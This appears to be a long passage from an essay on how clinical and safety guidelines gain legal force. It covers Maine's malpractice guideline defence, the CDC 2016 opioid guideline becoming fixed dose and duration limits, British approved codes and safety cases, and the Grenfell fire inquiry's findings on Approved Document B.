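Insurers used guidelines before courts had settled how much weight to give them. Mello describes a Utah insurer and a Colorado insurer that made compliance with their obstetrical guidelines a condition of malpractice cover. Health insurers used guidelines to decide which treatments to pay for. A doctor could therefore face pressure to follow guidelines that gave little protection in court. In *Wickline v. California* (1986), an appeals court warned that a doctor who accepts an insurer's limits against his own medical judgment remains responsible for the result.

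### Maine's one-way defense

Maine tried to make guidelines favor only doctors in malpractice cases. In *An Act to Establish the Rural Medical Access Program* (1990), its legislature set up a five-year Medical Liability Demonstration Project. Legislators hoped doctors would stop ordering unnecessary tests as protection against lawsuits if they knew in advance how much care the law required.

Committees made up mostly of doctors chose or wrote the guidelines, and the state licensing boards adopted them as rules. A participating doctor could then plead compliance as an affirmative defense, but had to prove it. Under the act, "only the physician or the physician's employer" could introduce the guidelines. Once the doctor had done so, the patient could offer evidence that the doctor had not complied. The project would start in a specialty only if at least half the doctors in that specialty signed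 up. At first it covered claims arising from 1992 through 1996.

Mello reads the act as completely barring patients from using guidelines, whether or not the doctor took part in the demonstration project. The text looks narrower for doctors who did not take part. In suits against them, it bars the project's guidelines "unless independently developed from a source other than the demonstration project". The committees had copied many of the guidelines from national medical societies, so a patient could at least have argued that the societies' original versions were still admissible.

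The General Accounting Office, which audited federal programs for Congress, studied the project in *Medical Malpractice* (1993). It counted 20 guidelines in anesthesiology, emergency medicine, obstetrics and gynecology, and radiology, although its list has 19 entries. Some were quite specific, such as one that called for an electrocardiogram from the past two years before a general anesthetic for healthy men between 40 and 50, but not for healthy women of the same age.

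Doctors joined in large numbers, from 87 percent of eligible radiologists to 92 percent of emergency physicians, even though a leading malpractice insurer had passed on warnings from its defense lawyers. The lawyers worried that patients would eventually win the right to use the guidelines too, and one predicted "check-list litigation (and perhaps check-list medicine)".

Doctors almost never used the defense. By September 1993, GAO had found no example of the guidelines affecting a lawsuit. Mello reports a single case in studies published by the end of 1997, and the project's supporters later concluded that no doctor had ever used the defense in court. The legislature extended the project by three years, as *An Act to Extend the Medical Liability Demonstration Project Deadline* (1995) proposed, and then let it lapse.

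Rough arithmetic makes this less surprising. GAO gives a 1991 rate of 13.9 claims per 100 doctors at the country's largest malpractice insurer. At that rate, the more than 400 participating doctors would have faced about 56 claims a year. Mello cites an estimate that the guidelines affected 3 to 4 percent of medical practice in Maine, which leaves perhaps two relevant claims a year. In some of those, the doctor would not have followed the guideline. Where the doctor clearly had, the patient's lawyer had good reason not to sue.

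Defense lawyers had their own reasons for caution. A guideline broad enough for the whole profession to accept was often too general to fit the facts of a particular case. The lawyers also preferred to show the jury a thoughtful doctor exercising judgment, and no court had yet tested the statute. In *Maine Physician Practice Guidelines*, Begel (1995) thought the defense would help only in a narrow set of cases. Maine already sent malpractice claims to a screening panel before trial. Begel argued that the legislature had designed the defense without considering how these panels worked, so doctors would still go through most of the usual procedure. She also doubted that the state could constitutionally deny patients the use of relevant evidence.

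The project's effect on medical practice is hard to judge. Mello cites an obstetrics study that found no significant fall in caesarean rates attributable to the project. GAO reported in *Maine Practice Guidelines* (1995) that it lacked the data to tell whether defensive medicine had changed, partly because the main insurer kept its claims in six incompatible systems.

Mello also considers the one-way rule unfair, and would let both sides use guidelines or neither, preferably neither. Maine's approach can be defended, though. If a guideline asks for more than ordinary practice, a doctor who follows it has almost certainly been careful, while a doctor who falls short of it may still have met the ordinary standard. Compliance would then be stronger evidence of care than departure is of negligence. This argument fails if the guideline is wrong, because the patient has no way to overcome it.

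Maine allowed its guidelines to change as medicine advanced. The advisory committees were responsible for recommending changes, and in March 1993, when the rules had been in force for little more than a year, the obstetrics committee updated its guidelines to match changes the national society had made.

### From local to national standards

Maine's defense covered a small part of medicine, so a broader change in malpractice law offers a better test of whether doctors respond to the standard a court will apply. Until the middle of the twentieth century, state courts generally judged a doctor by the practices of other doctors in the same locality. Frakes explains that this locality rule required doctors to follow local practice and required patients to prove that practice through local doctors, who were often unwilling to testify against a colleague. States replaced the rule with national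 standards at different times.

Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, used these changes as a natural experiment. He compared how often doctors in each state used various treatments and diagnostic procedures with the national rates. After a state adopted a national standard, the gap shrank by 30 to 50 percent. For example, if doctors in one state performed an operation on 30 of every thousand patients and the national rate was 20, the gap of ten would fall to between five and seven on Frakes's estimate.

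Frakes and colleagues (2015), in *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?*, found that county surgery rates also moved toward national rates. The effect was stronger in rural counties, where local custom had presumably differed most.

Moving toward the national rate does not necessarily improve care, since that rate may be too high or too low. The standard in these states was still custom, though on a larger scale, so the studies do not measure the effect of a written guideline. But they do suggest that doctors adjust to the content of the legal standard. Frakes and Jena argue that researchers may have underestimated the influence of malpractice law because they mostly studied caps on damages, which change how much a negligent doctor pays but not how negligence is defined.

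If courts began to treat a guideline as the standard of care, doctors would probably start to follow it. Experts could then truthfully testify that it described customary practice, even if no doctor had practiced that way when it was published. An early mistake in the guideline would become harder to correct because most doctors would already be making it.

### Professional guidance in English courts

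English law also defers to doctors, but it does not require them to agree. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor gave a psychiatric patient electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant, and the patient suffered fractures. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use a relaxant. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors would act differently. The hospital won. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that the supporting opinion must have a logical basis, although it expected that judges would rarely reject expert opinion for lacking one.

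Under this test a guideline should help a doctor who followed it more than it hurts one who did not. Following a respected national guideline is good evidence that a responsible body of opinion supports the treatment. A doctor who departed from it can still win by finding credible experts who would have done the same.

The most important guidelines in England come from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), a public body that advises the health service. NICE expects clinicians to take its guidelines into account but leaves them responsible for decisions about individual patients. In *Price v Cwm Taf University Health Board* (2019), a patient relied on NICE guidance in a claim over keyhole surgery on his knee. The High Court did not accept that departing from the guidance was enough on its face to establish negligence. A doctor may still need to explain a departure,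 and is in a weaker position without an explanation.

Guidance played a larger part when the UK Supreme Court stopped applying the *Bolam* test to the disclosure of risks. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), an obstetrician had not told Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, about a 9 to 10 percent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The shoulders did get stuck, and her son was born with severe disabilities. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks, including any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant.

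In support, the court quoted guidance from 2008 and 2013 by the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, to show how the profession's view of patients had changed. It noted that the Council had long asked for something similar. Even so, the health board was being sued over a birth in 1999, and it lost under a rule that the court explained partly through guidance written years later.

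### The American restatement of malpractice law

The American Law Institute approved a restatement of medical malpractice law in 2024. It defines reasonable care as what similar providers regard as competent in the circumstances, but it allows a finding that customary care was inadequate. Guidelines can be evidence of what competence requires, but following or departing from one does not decide the case.

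The move from custom to competence as the standard of care could matter a good deal for new guidance. Under the traditional rule, a doctor sued for ignoring a recent guideline can argue that hardly any doctors were following it yet. That defense is weaker if the standard is what competent doctors think they ought to do, because a guideline can be good evidence of that as soon as it is published.

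## The 2016 opioid prescribing guideline and its revision

Maine wrote its clinical guidelines into law, but doctors hardly ever used them in court. By contrast, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its opioid guideline in March 2016 as voluntary advice, and within a few years legislatures, insurers, pharmacies and medical boards had turned parts of it into fixed limits. The CDC objected, and in 2022 it replaced the guideline. The case is a fairly direct test of whether revising guidance removes the binding force that others have given it.

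### Voluntary advice with numbers in it

Opioids are strong painkillers such as morphine and oxycodone. More than 165,000 people in the United States died of overdoses related to prescription opioids between 1999 and 2014. *CDC Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Chronic Pain* (Dowell, Haegerich and Chou, 2016) was intended for family doctors and other primary care clinicians, who wrote nearly half of all opioid prescriptions and often felt they had too little training. Its 12 recommendations were mainly for adults whose pain had lasted more than three months. The guideline excluded patients in active cancer treatment, palliative care or end-of-life care, and described its recommendations as "voluntary, rather than prescriptive standards".

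Two of the recommendations contained numbers that other bodies later copied. The fifth concerns dose. Because opioids differ in strength, doctors convert doses into morphine milligram equivalents (MME), the amount of morphine with a similar effect. Under it, clinicians "should carefully reassess evidence of individual benefits and risks" when considering an increase to 50 MME a day or more, and should "avoid increasing dosage to ≥90 MME/day or carefully justify a decision" to go that high. The sixth concerns acute pain, the short-term kind that follows an injury. As originally worded, it states that three days of opioids or less "will often be sufficient" and that more than seven "will rarely be needed".

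The evidence behind these numbers was thin, as Dowell and colleagues acknowledged. Overdose risk clearly rose with dose, and patients taking 50 to 100 MME a day had roughly two to five times the risk of patients taking less than 20. But the experts advising the CDC agreed that they could not identify a single threshold for safe use. For acute pain they relied largely on clinical experience, and they disagreed about whether a range of up to seven days was too generous.

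The CDC graded the strength of each recommendation separately from the quality of its evidence. The advice on acute pain received an A for strength, which means it should apply to everyone in the group concerned. Its evidence was type 4, the weakest, which means "very little confidence in the effect estimate". The CDC's method allows this combination when the benefits of following the advice seem to greatly outweigh the harms. This is a reasonable way to advise doctors who can't wait for better evidence. But David Eddy had wanted to reserve the word "standard" for recommendations with solid evidence, and under the CDC's system a legislator could find a top grade on advice based mostly on expert opinion.

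The CDC promised to revisit the guideline "as new evidence becomes available", but it set no date.

### How the advice became limits

Before the CDC published its 2016 guideline, other guidelines had set opioid dose thresholds ranging from 90 to 200 MME a day, and Washington State already required doctors to consult a pain specialist before prescribing more than 120. The CDC guideline added a set of national figures issued by a federal health agency.

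The CDC also encouraged insurers to use the guideline. The 2016 text includes plans to identify "mechanisms that insurers and pharmacy benefit plan managers can use" to promote safer prescribing. Pharmacy benefit managers run drug coverage for insurers. Federal law requires most health plans to cover certain preventive services that other expert panels recommend, but Dowell and colleagues noted that this requirement did not apply to their recommendations. Insurers adopted the recommendations anyway, and by 2018 most state agencies running Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, reported implementing the guideline in at least part of their programs.

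Legislatures mostly adopted the 2016 guideline's figure for acute pain. According to *CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Pain* (Dowell, Ragan and colleagues, 2022), about half the states passed laws limiting first prescriptions for acute pain to seven days or fewer, and many insurers, pharmacy benefit managers and pharmacies adopted similar policies. Under the 2016 guideline, few patients were expected to need more than seven days, but the laws made that figure a maximum. Acute pain was a side issue in the guideline, which focused on chronic pain and did not cover pain after surgery.

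The dose threshold changed even more. The fifth recommendation was about raising a patient's dose. It let doctors exceed 90 MME with a careful justification, and it did not tell them to cut the dose of someone already above that level. *Toward Safer Opioid Prescribing in HIV care (TOWER)*, a clinical trial report, says some states nevertheless turned the threshold into a strict limit, in some cases as low as 30 MME. Price (2023), in *Taking the Pain out of Prescribing Opioids*, describes a Texas man with a long history of neck and back surgery who had taken 120 MME a day for years, until Medicaid would pay for only 60. His doctor said the lower dose happened to suit him, but other patients did not do as well. The CDC had not set a threshold at either 30 or 60 MME.

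The exception for justified doses was probably the hardest part to copy. An insurer's computer can check whether a prescription exceeds 90 MME, but a person has to read the patient's file to judge whether the doctor had a good reason, so applying the limit without the exception is much cheaper.

Pharmacies then applied their own limits. Maxim Eckmann, an anesthesiologist and former president of the Texas Pain Society, told Price that pharmacies would suddenly refuse to fill prescriptions for patients who had been stable on high doses for years. He said the large chains, especially CVS, Walgreens and Walmart, caused most of the trouble. None of the three replied to the magazine's requests for comment. Eckmann also said that medical boards, which license and discipline doctors, had started to enforce the limits, and that Medicaid and other payers treated them as a "hard stop".

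Many doctors changed their prescribing before a board acted. The Texas board could inspect a practice at random to decide whether it should count as a pain management clinic, which involved audits and background checks. Doctors told the Texas Medical Association that this prospect deterred well-meaning colleagues from prescribing opioids to patients who needed them. Langford and Chiu (2025), in *Opioid deprescribing*, describe a "regulatory cascade" in which each level of the health system passes control down to the next. Regulators and auditors watch clinicians, clinicians become afraid of wrongdoing, and patients are subjected to urine tests and treatment contracts. Earlier researchers developed the idea to explain access to addiction treatment, but it fits the Texas reports well.

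### What happened to prescribing

Lyu, Guy and colleagues (2023), in *State-to-State Variation in Opioid Dispensing Changes*, analyzed monthly data from pharmacies that fill about 92 percent of American retail prescriptions. They fitted separate trend lines to the periods before and after the guideline came out, using data from January 2012 to the end of 2018. Before the guideline, monthly opioid prescriptions were already falling by about 23 per 100,000 people each month. Afterwards they fell by about 49 each month. If the extra decline of 26 a month built up steadily, monthly prescriptions at the end of 2018 would have been about 850 per 100,000 people lower than the old trend implied, from a starting level of around 7,000 in 2012. Prescriptions of 90 MME a day or more also fell roughly twice as fast after the guideline as before.

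The change varied widely between states. In Massachusetts, the monthly decline grew from 27 to 36 prescriptions per 100,000 people, while in Mississippi it grew from 24 to 99. Lyu and colleagues found that a state's starting level explained little of the difference. State laws, insurers and medical boards may explain more of it, but the study did not test them. Prescription monitoring databases were also spreading at the time, so the guideline does not account for all of the national change.

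In *Changes in Initial Opioid Prescribing Practices*, Goldstick, Guy and colleagues (2021) studied patients who had filled no opioid prescription for a year, using data on 12.9 million people insured by one large company. The average first prescription had been getting longer and would have reached 6.95 days in 2017 if the trend had continued, but it was 6.38 days. The share of first prescriptions at 50 MME a day or more was 21.1 percent, against a projected 22.5 percent. The share of patients who started opioids kept falling, though more slowly than projected.

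Goldstick and colleagues, some of whom worked at the CDC, concluded that voluntary guidelines from trusted sources may change what doctors do. The results are compatible with that, but also with a larger role for compulsory rules. If a state passed a seven-day limit in 2017, this method would count the limit's effect as part of the guideline's. Either way, the effects on new patients were small, at about half a day of pills and 1.4 percentage points.

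The broadest evidence comes from *The impact of opioid prescribing guidelines on opioid dispensation* (Lim, Tope and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 190 studies and pooled 71 of them, covering guidelines from several countries. Among patients with chronic non-cancer pain, it found no clear change in the share receiving opioids and no immediate drop in dose, but the yearly trend in dose per person shifted downward by 10.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 0.6 to 19.2). For example, doses that had been falling by 2 percent a year before a guideline would fall by about 12 percent a year after it.

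That estimate rests on six patient groups from four studies, and the groups differ widely. The steepest change, a downward shift of 38.6 percent, was among American patients with sickle cell disease. The CDC had referred doctors to a separate guideline for these patients, so its own advice could have spread to patients it was not meant for. But in the same model, doses nearly doubled when the CDC guideline appeared, which is hard to believe, so I would not put much weight on either number.

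British Columbia is more informative because its prescribing standard was legally enforceable. The dose per person there fell by 8 percent at once, and the trend afterwards hardly changed. One province cannot prove much, but a rule that doctors must obey from a certain date would likely cause an abrupt drop, whereas advice tends to spread gradually.

Lim and colleagues also found signs that the guidelines affected patients they were not meant to cover. Four studies of cancer patients found that the share receiving opioids declined, while two found no change. It is uncertain whether the guidelines caused any of the changes reported in the review. Only 26 of the 190 studies were designed to measure a guideline's effect, and the others reported prescribing over a period in which a guideline was issued. North American prescribing had also been falling since the early 2010s, and governments were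 introducing other controls.

Fewer prescriptions do not necessarily mean better care. Goldstick and colleagues cite a 2019 study of long-term opioid patients that found more dose reductions, including rapid ones, in 2016 and 2017, although the CDC had recommended reducing doses slowly and in collaboration with the patient. Langford and Chiu add that declining opioid use in many countries has not consistently reduced deaths, probably in part because illicit fentanyl became more available.

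### The 2019 warning and the 2022 revision

In June 2019 Dowell, Haegerich and Chou, who wrote the guideline, objected in *No Shortcuts to Safer Opioid Prescribing* that some policies supposedly derived from it went beyond its recommendations. Insurers and clinicians had used the 90 MME threshold to justify abruptly ending coverage or prescriptions, although the recommendation did not address patients already on higher doses. Others had applied the thresholds to cancer pain, sickle cell crises and even opioids used to treat addiction.

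The warning had less standing than the 2016 guideline, which remained in effect. It was a journal article whose authors stated that their views were not necessarily the CDC's official position. O'Reilly reported in *How the CDC’s opioid prescribing guidance went astray* that Patrice Harris, then president-elect of the American Medical Association, welcomed the warning but said the misapplication was so broad "that it will be hard to undo the damage".

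The CDC published its revision in November 2022, more than six years after the original guideline. Dowell and colleagues wrote that misapplication of the original had contributed to untreated pain, severe withdrawal symptoms, overdoses and suicidal behavior. They warned against applying the new recommendations as "inflexible standards of care".

Two of the original authors helped write the revision, so they had some interest in blaming readers rather than the text. Their complaint is still fair on the main points, since the 2016 guideline plainly excluded cancer treatment and told doctors not to dismiss patients. It explains less convincingly how the limits arose. The CDC had put precise numbers into strongly graded recommendations and then worked with insurers to get them adopted, so it should not have been very surprised when insurers used the numbers.

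The CDC partly conceded this point in its revision. *Prescribing Opioids for Pain*, by Dowell, Ragan and colleagues, explains that commenters on the draft disagreed about whether to keep specific doses and durations. Some thought that any number could too easily become an inflexible standard, while others felt strongly that clinicians needed the information. The CDC moved the numbers into the supporting text and now recommends that clinicians avoid raising doses above levels "likely to yield diminishing returns".

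The revision's wording is much harder to turn into a statute or a computer check, and harder for a family doctor to apply to a particular patient. It also doesn't give insurers a new number to replace the old one, so an insurer that wants to follow the revision has to remove its limit or start reviewing individual cases. Both take more effort than changing the limit from 90 to another number.

### What the revision could change

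The CDC could withdraw its 2016 guideline but could not repeal the state laws based on it. Insurers and pharmacy chains can change their policies at any time, but the revision does not require them to.

In Texas, the old limits were still causing problems when Price wrote in early 2023. Eckmann said that the problem of pharmacies refusing prescriptions "doesn't seem to be going away yet". Ralph Menard, then president of the Texas Pain Society, said many primary care doctors were still prescribing no pain medication at all, and blamed the 2016 guideline. The state medical board had eased one source of fear in November 2022, when it rewrote a rule to let certain practices volunteer for an audit and, if they passed, avoid further audits for five years unless something specific, such as a complaint, triggered one.

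These reports date from less than four months after the revision, which is too soon to tell whether the limits have frozen or are just slow to change. They also come mostly from pain specialists, who see the patients other doctors have turned away. Measuring how far the limits have frozen would take a state-by-state count of the laws legislatures have since repealed, amended or kept, and a similar check of insurers' rules. The pooled prescribing studies don't measure this, because the newest guideline Lim and colleagues included dates from January 2022, before the revision.

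### How much of the force came from tort law

Eckmann told Price that people had come to see the guideline as "reflective of the standard of care for all physicians treating pain", but he named states, medical boards and payers as the enforcers. The CDC's account of how the guideline was misapplied also focuses on laws, regulations and the policies of insurers and pharmacies. Fear of malpractice suits may have made some doctors more cautious, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the fear of losing a license.

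A malpractice court would probably have applied the guideline more carefully than an insurer did by computer. A pain specialist sued over a high dose could have pointed out that the CDC wrote the guideline for primary care and allowed justified exceptions. A patient harmed by a sudden cutoff could have cited its recommendation of gradual reductions against the doctor. Patients had no comparable chance to argue about the guideline's meaning at a pharmacy counter.

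State laws could still make the seven-day figure relevant in tort cases, even though the CDC has since removed it from its recommendations. If a doctor in a state with a seven-day limit prescribes ten days of opioids for a broken wrist, no exception in the law applies, and the patient overdoses on the ninth day, a court could treat the violation as negligence per se.

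## British codes of practice, safety cases and the Grenfell fire

No statute set how binding the CDC's opioid guideline was, so legislatures, insurers and pharmacies decided for themselves. The British Parliament has settled this in advance by statute for some official guidance, with different rules for workplace safety and building work. Neither statute makes the guidance compulsory. But after a fire in June 2017 killed 72 people at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, a public inquiry found that many construction professionals had been treating the building guidance as if it were law.

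### Approved codes in criminal trials

Under section 16 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, HSE can approve a code of practice that gives practical guidance on the act's general duties or on safety regulations. It must first consult other public bodies and get the Secretary of State's consent. It then issues a notice naming the code, the legal provisions it covers and the date when approval takes effect.

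Under section 17, nobody is liable in a civil or criminal case merely for departing from a code. In a prosecution, however, the court can admit any provision of the code that is relevant to the alleged offence. If the prosecutor proves that the defendant did not follow that provision, the court must treat the point it covers as proved, unless the defendant shows that it complied with the law in some other way.

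Suppose a regulation requires employers to keep workers' hands away from a cutting blade, and the approved code recommends a fixed metal guard. An employer instead installs a light beam that stops the blade when a hand crosses it. If HSE prosecutes, it only has to show that there was no fixed guard. The employer must then convince the court that the light beam kept hands away from the blade as the regulation required.

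Under section 17, a British firm can always argue that its own method worked, although it has to prove this at its own expense. An American firm that broke a safety statute because it had found a better method would have a much narrower defence, since it would need one of the Restatement's excuses.

The shift in the burden of proof applies only to prosecutions. An injured worker who sues for negligence can cite the code, but section 17 does not require the employer to disprove anything. The section also has no matching rule for defendants who followed the code, although HSE says that following a code is enough.

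The act also protects defendants from being held to an outdated code. Section 17 applies only if there was an approved code at the time of the alleged offence, and under section 16 any reference to a code means the code as revised. Section 15 similarly lets ministers write regulations that refer to an outside document "as revised or re-issued from time to time". But HSE needs the same consultation and consent to revise or withdraw a code as to approve one, so a mistake in a code is harder to correct than a mistake in ordinary guidance.

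Readers can lose track of a text's legal status even when a statute defines it. HSE backed the construction safety regulations of 1994 and 2007 with approved codes, but published only ordinary guidance for the 2015 regulations. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) explains this in one footnote but calls the same 2015 guidance an approved code in another. A site manager could probably make the same mistake as an inquiry chaired by a retired appeal judge.

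### Reasonable practicability and good practice

Most of the act's general duties require firms to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators often call the goal ALARP, or "as low as reasonably practicable". Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), British courts have taken the phrase to mean that a firm must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

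This is stricter than Geistfeld's test for American negligence law, which compares a precaution's burden *B* directly with the expected harm *PL*. The British duty requires the precaution unless

*B* > *k* × *PL*

where *k* is some number greater than 1 that no statute specifies. A precaution that costs £5 million and prevents £3 million of expected harm fails the American test. A British inspector could still insist on it, because £5 million is not obviously out of all proportion to £3 million.

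Few firms can do this calculation for every hazard, and the law puts some pressure on them to get it right. Once a prosecutor has shown that an employer exposed people to a risk, the employer must prove that it did everything reasonably practicable to manage that risk, according to *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in the health and safety magazine SHP. In 2008 a parliamentary committee complained that the test was unclear and could add to employers' burdens. It wanted the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, to review the test, but the government refused.

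*HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's instructions for inspectors of major hazard sites, tells them to ensure that "relevant good practice" is in place. They can find good practice in approved codes, HSE guidance, recognised standards and industry practice, and should treat it as the "minimum compliance standard". If good practice fully meets the ALARP test, a firm does not need to weigh risk against cost itself, because HSE assumes that whoever established the practice has already done so. HSE adds that the firm still has the legal duty.

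These instructions give ordinary guidance more force than its wording suggests. HSE tells firms that they don't have to follow its guidance, but tells inspectors to look there for the minimum. Both can be true if a firm may substitute a measure that protects people equally well. But a firm that has read only the guidance could easily underestimate how much an inspector will expect of it. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases and the use of good practice* (2003), another text for inspectors, says at the start that HSE would not expect the average firm to look at it.

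Good practice is also easier to tighten than to loosen. Bampton (2025), in a talk published by the British Occupational Hygiene Society, repeated the rule about minimum compliance and added that relaxing control measures "will be exceptional". His examples were new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people thought and a large fall in the number of people at risk. Neither covers a measure that never worked. If interim guidance recommended a useless test and inspectors came to see it as good practice, a firm could presumably still argue for dropping it, but would have to overcome a presumption in favor of keeping it.

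### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

On July 6, 1988, a gas leak led to explosions on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and 167 men died. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended that operators of offshore installations submit safety cases to the regulator, and regulations requiring them followed in 1992. In a safety case, the operator describes its installation, identifies what could cause a major accident, and argues that its precautions reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

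Some onshore chemical plants were already submitting safety cases, but the regulator did not formally accept them and could only keep demanding improvements until it was satisfied. An official committee on major hazards had warned in 1979 that strict licensing tended to shift responsibility away from the operator and discourage innovation. Offshore, the regulator must accept the safety case before the operator can lawfully begin the activity it covers.

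Because the safety case must be accepted, published guidance considerably influences what is supposed to be the operator's own argument, as it does with other approvals. Suppose a recognised standard calls for a fire wall that can hold for two hours between the gas plant and the crew's quarters, but an operator wants to build a one-hour wall and add a new type of sprinkler. The inspector will start from the two-hour wall, and the operator has to show that the one-hour wall and sprinklers together protect the crew at least as well. Building the two-hour wall is the easier way to get the case accepted.

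The standard is still only a minimum. If the platform has an unusual layout, the inspector can accept that the wall is good practice and still ask what else the operator could reasonably do. HSE warns its inspectors that good practice may not exist for some of the hazards that safety cases cover, or may not go far enough. It also says that most guidance for industries on land does not adequately address risks to the public. A firm that followed such guidance could have protected its workers properly while leaving its neighbors poorly protected, as one would expect from Geistfeld's reasoning.

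An operator's own analysis matters more where good practice has not been established. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* refers inspectors to separate advice on what to expect from firms whose work is too new or unusual to have established good practice, or whose sites could suffer a disaster. Frontier AI would arguably meet both conditions, at least until someone publishes a text that inspectors accept as good practice.

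Sections 16 and 17 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, which give approved codes their legal weight, also apply to the current offshore safety case regulations (2015). A prosecutor could therefore use a relevant approved code against an operator even if the regulator had accepted its safety case.

### The legal status of Approved Document B

Building law in England also combines broad duties with detailed guidance. The Building Regulations set out what a building must achieve, and the Secretary of State approves documents describing ways to achieve it. For example, requirement B4(1) of the regulations is that external walls "shall adequately resist the spread of fire", given the building's height, use and position. Approved Document B, which covers fire safety, describes materials and tests that are supposed to meet that requirement.

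Section 7 of the *Building Act 1984* sets out how these documents affect liability in both civil and criminal cases. If someone is accused of breaking the regulations, the other side can rely on a failure to comply with the relevant document as "tending to establish liability", and the defendant can rely on compliance as "tending to negative liability", though neither is conclusive. Unlike an approved code, an approved document does not shift the burden of proof, but the Act expressly allows compliance to count in the defendant's favour.

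Parliament has also changed how section 7 identifies the right version of the guidance. The original text referred to a document that "at that time was approved", meaning at the time of the alleged breach. The current text, in *Part I Building Regulations* of the act, refers to the document approved for the provision "that applies in relation to the work in question". Building projects can last for years, and the new wording appears to let courts judge work that began under old regulations by the guidance that accompanied them.

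The government first published Approved Document B in 1985 and amended it many times. The 2006 edition, with amendments from 2007, 2010 and 2013, was in force during the refurbishment of Grenfell Tower from 2012 to 2016. These amendments did not keep up with changes in construction. The FBU, the firefighters' union, quotes the inquiry's finding that after the 2009 fire at Lakanal House, another London tower block, the government's deregulatory agenda dominated the responsible department, and that even matters affecting the safety of life "were ignored, delayed or disregarded".

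### How the guidance dealt with cladding

Approved Document B offered two routes for the external walls of tall buildings. A designer could have the whole cladding system tested in a large-scale fire and show that it met published criteria, or could follow the guidance on each part of the wall. Witnesses at the inquiry called the second option the linear route. On that route, insulation in a building with a storey at least 18 metres above the ground had to be "of limited combustibility". For the outer surface above that height, the document accepted a British rating called Class 0 or a European equivalent.

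The refurbishment covered Grenfell Tower with panels made of two thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that these panels were the main reason the fire spread rapidly. Class 0 concerns the surface of a product, but some participants argued that the stricter rule for insulation also covered a panel's core because it mentioned "filler material". The inquiry rejected this reading and found that Class 0 had never been an appropriate standard for such panels and that the guidance should have warned designers about them.

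The relevant section began with a general warning that combustible cladding could be dangerous on tall buildings. But anyone can check a rating without the judgment needed to apply a general warning. Insurers had similar reasons for keeping the CDC's dose threshold and dropping its exception for justified doses.

The advice on escape had a deeper problem. It assumed that a fire would usually stay in the flat where it started, so residents elsewhere could safely stay put. This was reasonable for a concrete tower, as Grenfell Tower was before its refurbishment, but not once builders began wrapping towers in a continuous layer of material that could carry fire past many flats at once. The inquiry called the failure to recognise this "a fundamental flaw" in the guidance. Apart from the expert witnesses, no witness appeared to have noticed the effect of the new materials, not even those from the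 government department or from the Building Research Establishment, which had developed the criteria for the fire test.

### Treating the guidance as the law

According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, many construction professionals "routinely regarded" the guidance as a definitive statement of what the regulations required. Many in the industry thought a panel with a Class 0 surface was safe on any building, and many believed a wall system that passed the large-scale fire test would inevitably satisfy the regulations. None of these beliefs had a basis in section 7, under which compliance with the guidance only tends to count against liability.

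The inquiry thought the misunderstanding was inevitable when officials wrote guidance in prescriptive terms without clearly stating that following it might not be enough. It also found that many professionals were uncomfortable with the broad wording of the regulations and wanted to be told what to do. Many were not competent to work out which materials would satisfy a requirement to "adequately resist" fire.

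Some of these witnesses had an obvious interest in blaming the guidance, and the refurbishment had not followed all of it, since the insulation boards did not meet its standard for tall buildings. Most of the witnesses involved in the design thought the project had used the linear route or did not know which route it had used. Grenfell therefore suggests that an industry can trust a document as a measure of safety without reading it closely. It is weak evidence of what happens when a careful designer follows bad guidance exactly.

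Designers also had access to stricter advice. Since 2008 the Centre for Windows and Cladding Technology, an industry body, had asked in its standard for proof that a composite panel as a whole performed properly in a fire. The specification for the Grenfell refurbishment cited that standard. In June 2014 a group representing building inspectors warned that a material with a good rating for the spread of flame across its surface could still be combustible. The simplest option it recommended was to make every element of the cladding from materials of limited combustibility.

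In April 2017, two months before the fire, the Centre for Windows and Cladding Technology warned that strict compliance with Approved Document B did not guarantee adequate performance. It added that the industry was now reading the rule for insulation more broadly and that ordinary aluminium composite panels did not meet it. The inquiry noted that this warning came too late for the refurbishment, and it did not think the rule could be read that broadly. Even so, parts of the industry were using this strained reading to correct a weakness that the government had left in the text.

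If a court applied the reasoning of *The T. J. Hooper* to these facts, the older warnings would be good evidence that a careful designer would have done more than Approved Document B recommended. A rule that courts should use the current version of guidance would not have helped, because the official text was in force throughout and the government had not revised it properly.

### The argument for clear guidance

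The case for detailed guidance is still strong. In *Reclaiming health*, a 2011 review for the government, Ragnar Löfstedt called approved codes a vital part of the system because they give practical examples of how to comply. He thought they could be "particularly valuable" to small and medium-sized firms. A small builder cannot afford a fire engineer for every job and may waste money on the wrong precautions if the law's only standard is a word like "adequately". Löfstedt also worried about attempts to cover every conceivable risk, sometimes at the expense of the significant ones.

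Inspectors also need a benchmark. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, a local authority normally has five weeks to pass or reject the plans for a building, or up to two months if both sides agree. Even two months is a short time for an official to decide from first principles whether an unfamiliar wall will resist fire. Published guidance also makes it easier to treat builders alike.

Löfstedt nevertheless found some codes out of date and others too long, technical and complex, and recommended that HSE review all of them. The approved codes had aged as well, even though they are supposed to be the part of the system that HSE controls most closely. Small firms are especially exposed to outdated advice because they are the least able to tell that it is wrong.

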